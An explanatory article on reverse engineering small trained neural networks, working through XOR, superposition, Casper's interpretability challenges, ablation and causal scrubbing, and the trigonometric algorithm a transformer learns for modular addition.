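# Reverse engineering small trained neural networks: methods, effort, and the comparison with large language models

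## What it means to explain a small trained network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a pair of integers, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. The network's builders therefore know how they trained it and can measure how often it is right, but they do not know what steps it takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison to reverse engineering a compiled program when the machine code runs but the readable source code is missing.

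In one branch of the field, researchers train a very small network on a single algorithmic task, then try to work out from the weights how the network does it. An algorithmic task is one whose correct answers follow from an exact rule, such as adding two numbers modulo 113 or finding the second-largest number in a list.

### The parts of a network

The smallest working part is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the non-linear step, extra layers would add nothing, because two purely linear layers multiply out into one linear layer with different weights (Jurafsky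 and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*).

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, arranges neurons in layers. Every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, and nothing flows backwards. A recurrent network has a loop. It reads a sequence one item at a time, and at each item it computes a new list of activations, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the new input. The recurrent networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), use the update h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + V·x(t)), where W and V are tables of weights. The network uses the same two tables at every step, so it applies them ten times to read a list of ten numbers.

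Current language models use a design called the transformer. For each position in its input, a transformer holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it gives the available positions weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted average of their contents. An MLP then works on each position separately. Because layers only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth equals the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this property as central because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components.

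A network that chooses among several answers outputs a score, called a logit, for each one, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Training begins with small random weights. A loss function converts the logits into probabilities and gives a higher loss when the correct answer has a lower probability. Gradient descent then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this many times, and nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person can interpret.

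### A network computed by hand

The exclusive or, XOR for short, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron of the simple kind then in use can compute it. Such a neuron splits the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden neurons and an output neuron are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give this solution, which they take from an earlier textbook:

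h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron counts the ones in the input. The second is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output neuron subtracts twice its value, which cancels the count of two. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of hidden activations, so the network can't distinguish between them after the first layer. This is correct for XOR because both have the same answer.

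Six weights and three biases specify the network. Jurafsky and Martin chose these values themselves instead of training the network. Training would probably have produced less tidy numbers, because infinitely many settings give the same outputs and training usually stops at one without round numbers. For instance, doubling the weights and bias that feed into h₁ and halving the weight that leads out of it changes no output. Part of reverse engineering a trained network is undoing such arbitrary choices before looking for a pattern.

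### When neurons do not have one meaning each

Both hidden neurons above have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "both inputs are 1". Many networks do not have a separate neuron for each feature, which makes them harder to explain. In language models especially, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

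One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first unambiguous demonstration, as far as they knew. They trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. The results depended on how often the features were present. When the features were always present, a network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

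In the pentagon arrangement, an active feature produces false readings along the other features' directions, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is 0.31 along either neighbouring direction and −0.81 along either of the two far directions. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the positive ones. Interference does little harm as long as two features seldom occur together, which is why rarity matters so much in the experiment. With more dimensions, a network can represent many more features with little interference. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with n.

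Superposition means that individual neurons may be the wrong units to study when reading weights, and that the right units are directions, which must first be found. It is less certain how far superposition accounts for neurons with several meanings in large models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for language models, partly because later work showed that neurons can have several meanings even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

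### Why researchers train small networks on one task

When a network is trained on modular addition, the researcher knows the correct output for every input and has to find out only how this particular network computes it and where it fails. Researchers have no such reference for checking a proposed explanation of a language model, because nobody can write down the correct output for an arbitrary piece of text.

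Sometimes the researcher can also run the network on every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a task with 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on all the rest, so their accuracy figure has no sampling error. ARC's list-processing networks are also small, but they take real numbers as inputs, so testing every input is impossible.

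A small network also has few enough weights that a person can print them out and look at each one. Training takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it from different random starting points or with a different modulus to see whether a finding is specific to one network or holds across networks trained on the task. Nanda and colleagues ran such checks across several network depths, fractions of the data used for training, and moduli.

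This work is interesting only because the networks were trained rather than hand-written. When a person, a compiler or an AI model writes a network's weights, it starts with a method and chooses weights to carry it out, so the explanation exists before the weights do. The textbook XOR network is an example. Hand-written networks can serve as practice material, or as a test of whether an analysis tool finds a method known to be there. A network trained by gradient descent has no author to consult, and its method may be one that no programmer would have thought of. Language models present the same difficulty, and they also have billions of weights and use the same ones for a great many tasks.

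Researchers who study small networks are often cautious about whether their lessons carry over to large ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to explain a language model fully should be able to explain a network with a few hundred weights that does one of the tasks in ARC's collection, since language models can easily do those tasks. By this argument, failing to explain the small networks is informative, though explaining them would not guarantee success with language models.

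### How the work developed

Researchers were trying to read trained networks before the field had a name. In the 1990s they trained recurrent networks and extracted finite-state automata, machines that follow a fixed table of rules, from them. Barez and colleagues count this among the forerunners of present work. Modern work began with image models. In 2020 Olah and co-workers described image classifiers as features joined by weights into circuits, which are parts of a network that each carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. In one example, neurons that detect curves feed later neurons that respond to more complex shapes. From 2021 researchers applied the same approach to transformers and language models. In 2022 Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks could reach perfect accuracy on their training examples and, long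 afterwards, improve abruptly on examples they had never received. These transformers were small enough to reverse engineer, and Nanda and colleagues did so for modular addition within a year. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended their analysis to other group operations, the wider family of mathematical rules to which modular addition belongs.

### Three standards of explanation

Explaining a network can mean quite different things. The weakest sense is stating which function of the input the network computes. A stronger one is identifying which weights and neurons carry out each step. The strictest is deriving the network's accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on examples.

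XOR is enough to show how far apart these standards are. Suppose somebody receives a trained network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, but no documentation. They feed it the four possible pairs of binary inputs and get back 0, 1, 1, 0. This identifies the rule as XOR, so they have met the first standard without looking at the weights.

They still do not know the mechanism. The network might count ones, like the textbook version. It might equally have these weights:

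h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

This second network computes the distance between the two inputs, without counting anything. The distance is 0 when the inputs agree and 1 when they differ. The two networks give identical outputs on all four pairs, so testing them on those pairs cannot tell them apart.

Four test runs show 100% accuracy, but the networks make errors when their inputs are imperfect. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.25, and any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. The counting network then answers 1 exactly when the sum of its inputs lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The two errors together have a standard deviation of about 0.354, so they shift the sum by more than 0.5 in a given direction 7.9% of the time. When the true bits are equal, the sum starts at 0 or 2, and only a shift in one direction causes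 a mistake. When they differ, the sum starts at 1 and a shift in either direction causes a mistake, so the error rate is 15.7%. By the same reasoning, the distance network makes errors on 15.7% of equal bits and 7.9% of unequal ones.

If equal and unequal pairs are equally common, both networks are right 88.2% of the time. If nine pairs in ten are equal, the counting network is right 91.3% of the time and the distance network 85.1%. Someone who knows only that the network "does XOR" can't tell which figure applies. They could measure its accuracy on thousands of noisy pairs, but that wouldn't explain why the network is right that often.

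Trained networks can also perform the same task in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts 2023 work by Zhong and colleagues, who found at least two algorithms for modular addition, which they named the "clock" and the "pizza", and found that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs in testing can rely on very different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

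Researchers disagree about which standard an explanation should meet. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition, which refers to human-understandable algorithms, fits the middle one. ARC uses the strictest standard. For a network trained to minimise a loss, it regards an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of that loss based on reasoning from the network's structure. For a network that picks one of ten answers, "10% accurate" is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one, and it can be made without looking at the weights. A good estimate need not be easy for a person to read, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right name for its goal. The choice of standard also affects how much work a project takes. For a network with two hidden neurons, naming XOR took four test runs, whereas the accuracy figures required the weights, a model of the noise and a separate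 argument for each kind of input.

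## The working procedure, shown on a small image classifier

Attempts to reverse engineer a small network tend to follow the same steps. Researchers choose a behaviour to explain, look at the outputs and the weights nearest to them, reduce the activations to a few directions, and form a hypothesis. They then test parts of the hypothesis by changing activations inside the network, and finally test it as a whole. Write-ups usually make this process look tidier than it was because they leave out the approaches that failed.

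A network that classifies handwritten digits makes a good example because the people who explained it did not know what task it performed. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released it in February 2023 as one of two public challenges. According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the aim was to try the field's methods on problems that the solvers had not picked. Casper made up a rule that labels about half of all digit images 1 and the rest 0, trained the network on those labels, and kept the rule secret. Solvers had to recover the rule and explain how the network carries it out. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the answer at a hackathon, and Heimersheim published it in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* under the user name StefanHex (2023).

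The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce it to 400 numbers. A layer of 200 neurons takes these numbers as input, and an output layer converts the neurons' activations into two logits, one per label. Casper gave four hints: there are two labels, the network classifies 95.58% of test images correctly, one sentence is enough to describe the rule, and a particular image of a handwritten 1 may be helpful.

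### Fixing the behaviour to explain

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which describes a testing method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a behaviour as the average of a function over a set of inputs. The function might be the network's loss, or it might be 1 when the network gives a certain label and 0 otherwise. A researcher has to choose both the function and the inputs, and an explanation that holds for one choice may fail for another.

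Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had the MNIST images but not Casper's labels, so they set out to explain the labels that the network itself gives. This would have been the right target even with Casper's labels, because the network gets more than 4% of images wrong and a complete explanation has to cover those mistakes.

The experimenter must also choose between counting correct labels and using a continuous measure. Counts are easy to understand, but they miss changes too small to flip a label, and they cannot fall any further once a network gets nothing right. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of the small language model GPT-2, therefore includes a continuous measure with room to change among its conditions for drawing causal conclusions.

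### Outputs and the last layer of weights

With two labels, a natural continuous measure is the logit difference, the logit for label 1 minus the logit for label 0. The network answers 1 when it is positive. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the 200 activations a₁ to a₂₀₀ plus a bias, the difference is a weighted sum too:

logit difference = Σᵢ (w₁ᵢ − w₀ᵢ)·aᵢ + constant

Here w₁ᵢ and w₀ᵢ are the weights from neuron i to the two logits. Subtracting one from the other shows which way the neuron pushes the answer and how hard. The constant is the same for every image, so it can't explain why two images get different labels.

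When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn weighted each neuron by its typical activation, they found that all the neurons with a noticeable effect pushed towards label 1. They had expected some to push towards each label. The pattern suggested that the network detects evidence of label 1 and gives label 0 to everything else, but it did not show what that evidence was.

### Reducing 200 activations to two directions

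Each image produces 200 activations, which together form a point in a 200-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the neurons' activations. If the first few account for most of the variance, a researcher can plot the points along only those directions and lose little.

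In the digit network, two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the variance. When plotted along them, nearly all the images lay on two straight arms that met in a V. Images with label 0 sat at the corner, and images with label 1 lay further out along both arms. The network therefore appeared to give label 1 for either of two separate reasons, and label 0 when neither applied.

PCA does not guarantee that its directions mean anything. They have to be at right angles, but the features the network represents may not be. Here the first direction ran across the V and the second ran up it, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted a line to each arm and studied those lines instead. Using PCA also means assuming that what varies most matters most, which is often true but needs checking. For tasks with a known mathematical structure, another set of directions may work better. For modular addition, researchers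 use Fourier analysis.

### From pictures to a rule

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation to find out what the arms represented. This technique starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels by gradient ascent until a chosen neuron or direction is as active as possible. The resulting image is meant to show what that neuron or direction responds to.

Their first visualisations, of the logit difference and the PCA directions, were not very clear. They then visualised each of the 200 neurons and noticed two main types of picture, one that looked like a 1 and one that looked like a photographic negative of a 1. The neurons behind the first type made up one arm of the V, and the neurons behind the second type made up the other.

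There are good reasons not to rely on feature visualisations alone. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks treat natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which the visualisations gave people no better insight than looking at examples from the data.

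Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took ideas from the pictures and checked them against actual inputs. Casper's hint image, the handwritten 1, was at the very tip of one arm. The image at the tip of the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them. They then tried the negative of the hint image, with light and dark exchanged, and it fell exactly in the direction of the second arm. They called the two templates "1" and "anti-1".

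The remaining job was to find a precise formula. They judged candidates in two ways: by how cleanly a candidate score separated the two labels, and by how closely it tracked an image's position along the first PCA direction. The labels give only a yes or no for each image, while the position is a continuous quantity, so it was more useful for telling a nearly right formula from a poor one. Their final score multiplies each pixel xₚ of an image by the matching pixel cₚ of the hint image minus one half, and adds up the results:

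s(x) = Σₚ xₚ·(cₚ − ½)

Pixels inside the stroke of the hint image raise the score s, and pixels outside it lower s. The rule gives label 0 when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and label 1 otherwise. About 17,000 images score above this band, 14,000 below it, and 29,000 inside it.

Casper's actual rule sounds different. It uses the L1 distance between an image and the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels, and gives label 1 to images at a small or large distance and label 0 to those in between. The two rules are nearly the same, however. Put both images on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that every pixel of the hint image is exactly 0 or 1. Then |xₚ − cₚ| = cₚ − 2xₚ(cₚ − ½), and adding over all pixels gives

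L1 distance = (a constant) − 2·s(x).

A smaller distance therefore means a higher score, and a band of distances corresponds to a band of scores. The match is close but not perfect because real MNIST images have some grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

The recovered rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of images, compared with about half for guessing. The network follows Casper's rule on only 95.58% of test images, so even someone who knew that rule could hardly have predicted the network better with a one-sentence rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the remaining disagreement was plausibly due to the network's errors.

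The hint made this part too easy. Casper regretted including it and said that one person had used it to find the rule only by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs. Casper was still confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

### Changing activations inside the network

Two groups of neurons were active when an image resembled one of the templates, but this correlation does not establish that the network relies on them. Ablation tests that directly by replacing a component's activations and observing how the output changes. The researcher has to choose the replacement value, and several are in use.

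| Ablation | Replacement value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 may be an unusual value for the component |
| Noise | the value after adding random noise to the input | can push the network far outside its normal range |
| Minimum | the lowest value on any input in the dataset | makes sense only if the lowest value means "nothing detected" |
| Mean | the average over a dataset | removes all normal variation |
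| Resampling | the value from another input | depends on which other inputs are eligible |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer mean and resampling ablation to zero and noise ablation. Mean and resampling ablation keep a component closer to its usual activations and remove only the information that differs between inputs. The paper lists six choices in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate the proposed circuit or everything outside it, and whether to cut a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same set of choices.

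Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with zero ablation, which seemed safe for neurons that respond only to special patterns. Setting the "anti-1" detectors to zero pushed almost every image into label 1, although it should have removed a reason for that label. When these detectors don't detect their patterns, their joint contribution to the logit difference is negative, which helps keep ordinary images at label 0. Zero was higher than this resting value, so the ablation had partly switched the detectors on.

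Minimum ablation fixed this, because each neuron's lowest value across the dataset is a good approximation of its value when it detects nothing. The results then matched the hypothesis closely. On images that resemble the "anti-1" template, ablating the "anti-1" detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance, about 50%, while ablating the "1" detectors made hardly any difference. On images that resemble the "1" template, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups ruined performance on both kinds of image.

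Removing each group and testing on both kinds of image gives the experiment a built-in control. Removing any large set of neurons may do damage, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. For example, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention and MLP components for six tasks in five language models. Ablating a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating a different task's circuit hurt almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average gap of only 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. The digit network's two groups pass this kind of comparison easily.

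These ablations show that the detectors are necessary. They do not test the rest of the hypothesis, such as the claims that the other neurons are irrelevant and that a "1" detector carries no information beyond the similarity score.

### Testing the whole hypothesis at once

Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test every part of a hypothesis in one experiment. If the hypothesis is right, many changes inside the network should not affect its behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these changes as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

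Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines their results, and component C does nothing useful. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is above 3 in both, so A's activations on the two inputs should be interchangeable. B's activations are not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

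1. Write the network as a graph of components, write the explanation as a simpler graph, and state which component corresponds to which step of the explanation.
2. Draw a reference input at random, and start from the output.
3. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, draw a new input on which the corresponding step of the explanation has the same value as on the reference input. For the components that do not matter, draw any input.
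4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each important component, working back to the network's inputs, so that a single run may combine activations from dozens of different inputs.
5. Compute the output, compare it with the correct answer for the reference input, and average over many runs.

Redwood Research chose resampling over zero or mean ablation because "this component doesn't matter" usually means only that the component's activations carry no relevant information about the current input. The network may well still depend on those activations having their normal size and spread. Swapping in the activations from another input removes exactly the information about the current input.

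Redwood tried the method on a small three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It is right 99.99% of the time on random strings. Earlier work had suggested that the network performs two tests. The count test checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting test checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened, so "())(" passes the first and fails the second. The researchers believed that two attention heads (units that perform attention in parallel within a layer) handled the count test and a third handled the nesting test. They scored each version of the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled.

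The simple version recovered 88%. The researchers' earlier study of the network had indicated that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, and adding this raised the score to 93%. The 88% score alone would not have revealed this omission. The researchers then specified how the nesting head gets its information, and the score fell to 77%. They had assumed that an earlier head, which calculates the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string, ignores everything before that position. It actually attends somewhat to earlier brackets, and correcting for this raised the score to 84%. With all the detailed claims combined, the hypothesis recovered 72%. It was broadly right but still left out some routes through the network or some features.

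It is hard to judge how good 72% is. The scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Its loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 of a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, because the scrubbed network gives high probabilities even to its wrong answers. One of the method's inventors later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages.

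Even a good score can't show which of two features the network uses if they always occur together in the data. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes causal scrubbing impractical in deep networks. Some researchers accept a weaker test, such as mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that fall short of causal scrubbing's standard, and defends mean ablation on the grounds that its distortions should usually make an explanation look worse rather than better. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical foundation for a related method, the interchange intervention, which also swaps activations between inputs. This method includes swaps that should change the output, and checks that the output changes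 as predicted.

Under the hypothesis for the digit network, the 200 neurons consisted of 48 "1" detectors, 31 "anti-1" detectors and 121 neurons that do nothing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced all 200 activations at once. For each neuron that should do nothing, they used its activation on a random image. For a "1" detector that should be inactive on the current image, they used its activation on any other image where it should be inactive. If it should be active, they used its activation on an image with a similar score, since no two images have exactly the same score. They treated the "anti-1" detectors the same way.

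Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same after the swaps. The figure fell below 93% only when the scores of swapped images could differ by more than 1%. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the network's label differs from the rule's on 3.8% of images, and swaps that follow the rule can't reliably preserve those differences. Casper considered this test the most compelling evidence in the solution.

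The solution identifies the rule and traces the mechanism from the 200 neurons to the answer. It does not trace how the two convolutional layers turn pixels into a similarity score, so it meets the middle standard only for the last part of the network. The strictest standard was not attempted. The 95.58% accuracy was measured, and the explanation gives no way to calculate it from the weights.

### A network that had not learned its rule

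Casper's companion challenge was a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives one of two labels. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly. The secret labelling program was more complicated this time, combining inequalities such as x² < 200√y with a term that depends on the remainder when the whole-number part of x^1.5 is divided by 8.

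Heimersheim and Hobbhahn followed much the same procedure. They fixed the attention weights at their averages and found that the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs, so variation in attention had little effect. They then ran PCA on the residual stream after the attention layer and again found two important directions. The network gives label 1 roughly when a pair exceeds a threshold on both, and the MLP computes this "and". With attention fixed, a pair's position along each direction is a number for x plus a number for y. When they scrubbed the "both thresholds" hypothesis, accuracy on all pairs fell from 98.6% to 94.1%. They attributed one or two points of the drop to ignoring a third direction.

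They did not find Casper's program. They argued that it could not be read off the weights because the network had never learned it. In their view, the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled the gaps by interpolation. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", noting that it did not explain why the network's errors cluster along the curved boundaries between labels. Another researcher later argued that the network does have a coherent method. In this account, its neurons assign labels to stretches of each row of the table of pairs, and four of the 1,024 MLP neurons are enough to reproduce 98.7% of its answers.

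This solution traces much of the mechanism but doesn't produce a rule that fits in a sentence. A network may not compute the function its trainer had in mind. The best description Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could give of this transformer's function was four lists of numbers, two thresholds and a logical AND.

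## Working out an algorithm from weights: modular addition

In the field's best-known success, Nanda and colleagues worked out from a network's weights that it did addition modulo 113 using a method based on trigonometry. The network was similar to Casper's transformer, except that Casper's never learned the rule behind its labels.

### The network and its delayed generalisation

The input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. The network looks up each symbol in a table of weights and gets a list of 128 numbers, the symbol's embedding. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where an MLP of 512 neurons processes it. A final table of weights converts the result into 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. When Nanda and colleagues removed the route around the MLP, accuracy did not change, which indicates that nearly all the information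 the network uses to answer passes through the 512 neurons.

The training set contained 30% of the pairs, or 3,830. Every training step used all of them and applied weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public rerun of the experiment, the network got more than 99% of its training pairs right by step 136. It then stayed near chance on the other pairs for thousands of steps. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps. This late rise in accuracy is the grokking that Power and colleagues had described.

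The network grokked only under certain conditions. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised at once, and when trained on 10% or 20%, it still had not generalised after 40,000 steps. It never grokked without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more pairs requires larger weights, while a general method needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs. Weight decay therefore favours the general method once the training set is large enough.

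### Waves in the weights

Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed early on that activations inside the network rise and fall regularly as a and b increase. For example, the first head's attention to a goes through 35 cycles as a runs through its range, and the first MLP neuron's activation goes through 42.

The discrete Fourier transform measures such patterns by rewriting any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. The wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the range. Each frequency has a cosine part and a sine part, so the transform turns 113 numbers into 113 coefficients and loses no information. A list with no periodic pattern generally needs most of the coefficients. The embedding table needed only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.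 Four networks trained from other random starting points had three or four key frequencies each, and these differed between networks.

A Fourier transform only helps if it matches the task. Earlier studies of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found that the networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that finding to the choice of transform. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 3 × 6 = 3¹ × 3³ = 3⁴ = 4. The network multiplies by adding exponents. A Fourier transform over the exponents, instead of the numbers themselves, therefore shows only a few frequencies, as with addition.

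### Addition as rotation

For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa on a circle of radius 1. Adding b to a corresponds to rotating that point by a further angle wb. Adding 113 rotates it through exactly k full turns, back to where it started, so the reduction modulo 113 needs no separate step.

To find the coordinates after a turn, write the point at angle α as cos α times the horizontal unit step (1, 0) plus sin α times the vertical unit step (0, 1). A turn through β carries the horizontal step to (cos β, sin β) and the vertical step to (−sin β, cos β). Adding the two parts gives

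cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With α = wa and β = wb, the right-hand sides contain only products of a number from a's embedding and a number from b's. To test a candidate answer c, turn the result back by wc, using the same rule with a negative angle:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights in its output layer. The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which means that c is the right answer. The network does this for each key frequency and adds the results:

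logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Multiplying is the difficult part for a network because a layer of weights only adds, but attention can do some of it. The weight a head gives to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, and the head multiplies this weight by contents that are also waves. In two of the four heads, this yields products at a single frequency. The other two heads together amplify all five frequencies and pass them on, and the MLP computes the remaining products.

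### A small case, and why one frequency is not enough

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, which leaves 2 on division by 7. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a circle, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782). The identities give

cos: (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin: (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

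This is the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Turning it back by each candidate's angle gives the logits in the second column below. The next two columns show the same calculation with k = 2 and k = 3.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
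| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the next-best answer scores only 0.38 lower. The next-best answers differ from one frequency to another, so their high scores cancel when the frequencies are added together, and the margin grows to 3.5.

At p = 113 the points on the circle are much closer together, so any single frequency leaves a margin of only 1 − cos(2π/113), about 0.0015. Frequency 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8 and 0.994 to one that is wrong by 16. Frequency 35 rules out the answer that is wrong by 8, giving it −0.990, but gives 0.961 to the one that is wrong by 16. Frequency 52 gives that answer −0.65. With all five key frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and no other scores more than 2.59. This margin of 2.41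 is over 1,500 times the margin from one frequency. A network could get the same margin from one frequency only by making its logits very large, which weight decay discourages.

### Checking the formula against the network

Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula's five free coefficients to 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million numbers in all. The fitted formula explained 95% of the variance in these logits.

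The weights that connect the neurons to the logits also have the predicted form. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their size. Each wave has its own weighted sum of neuron activations. If the formula is right, these sums should be multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and such multiples explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of their variance. Most neurons also respond mainly to one key frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of that frequency and their products account for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

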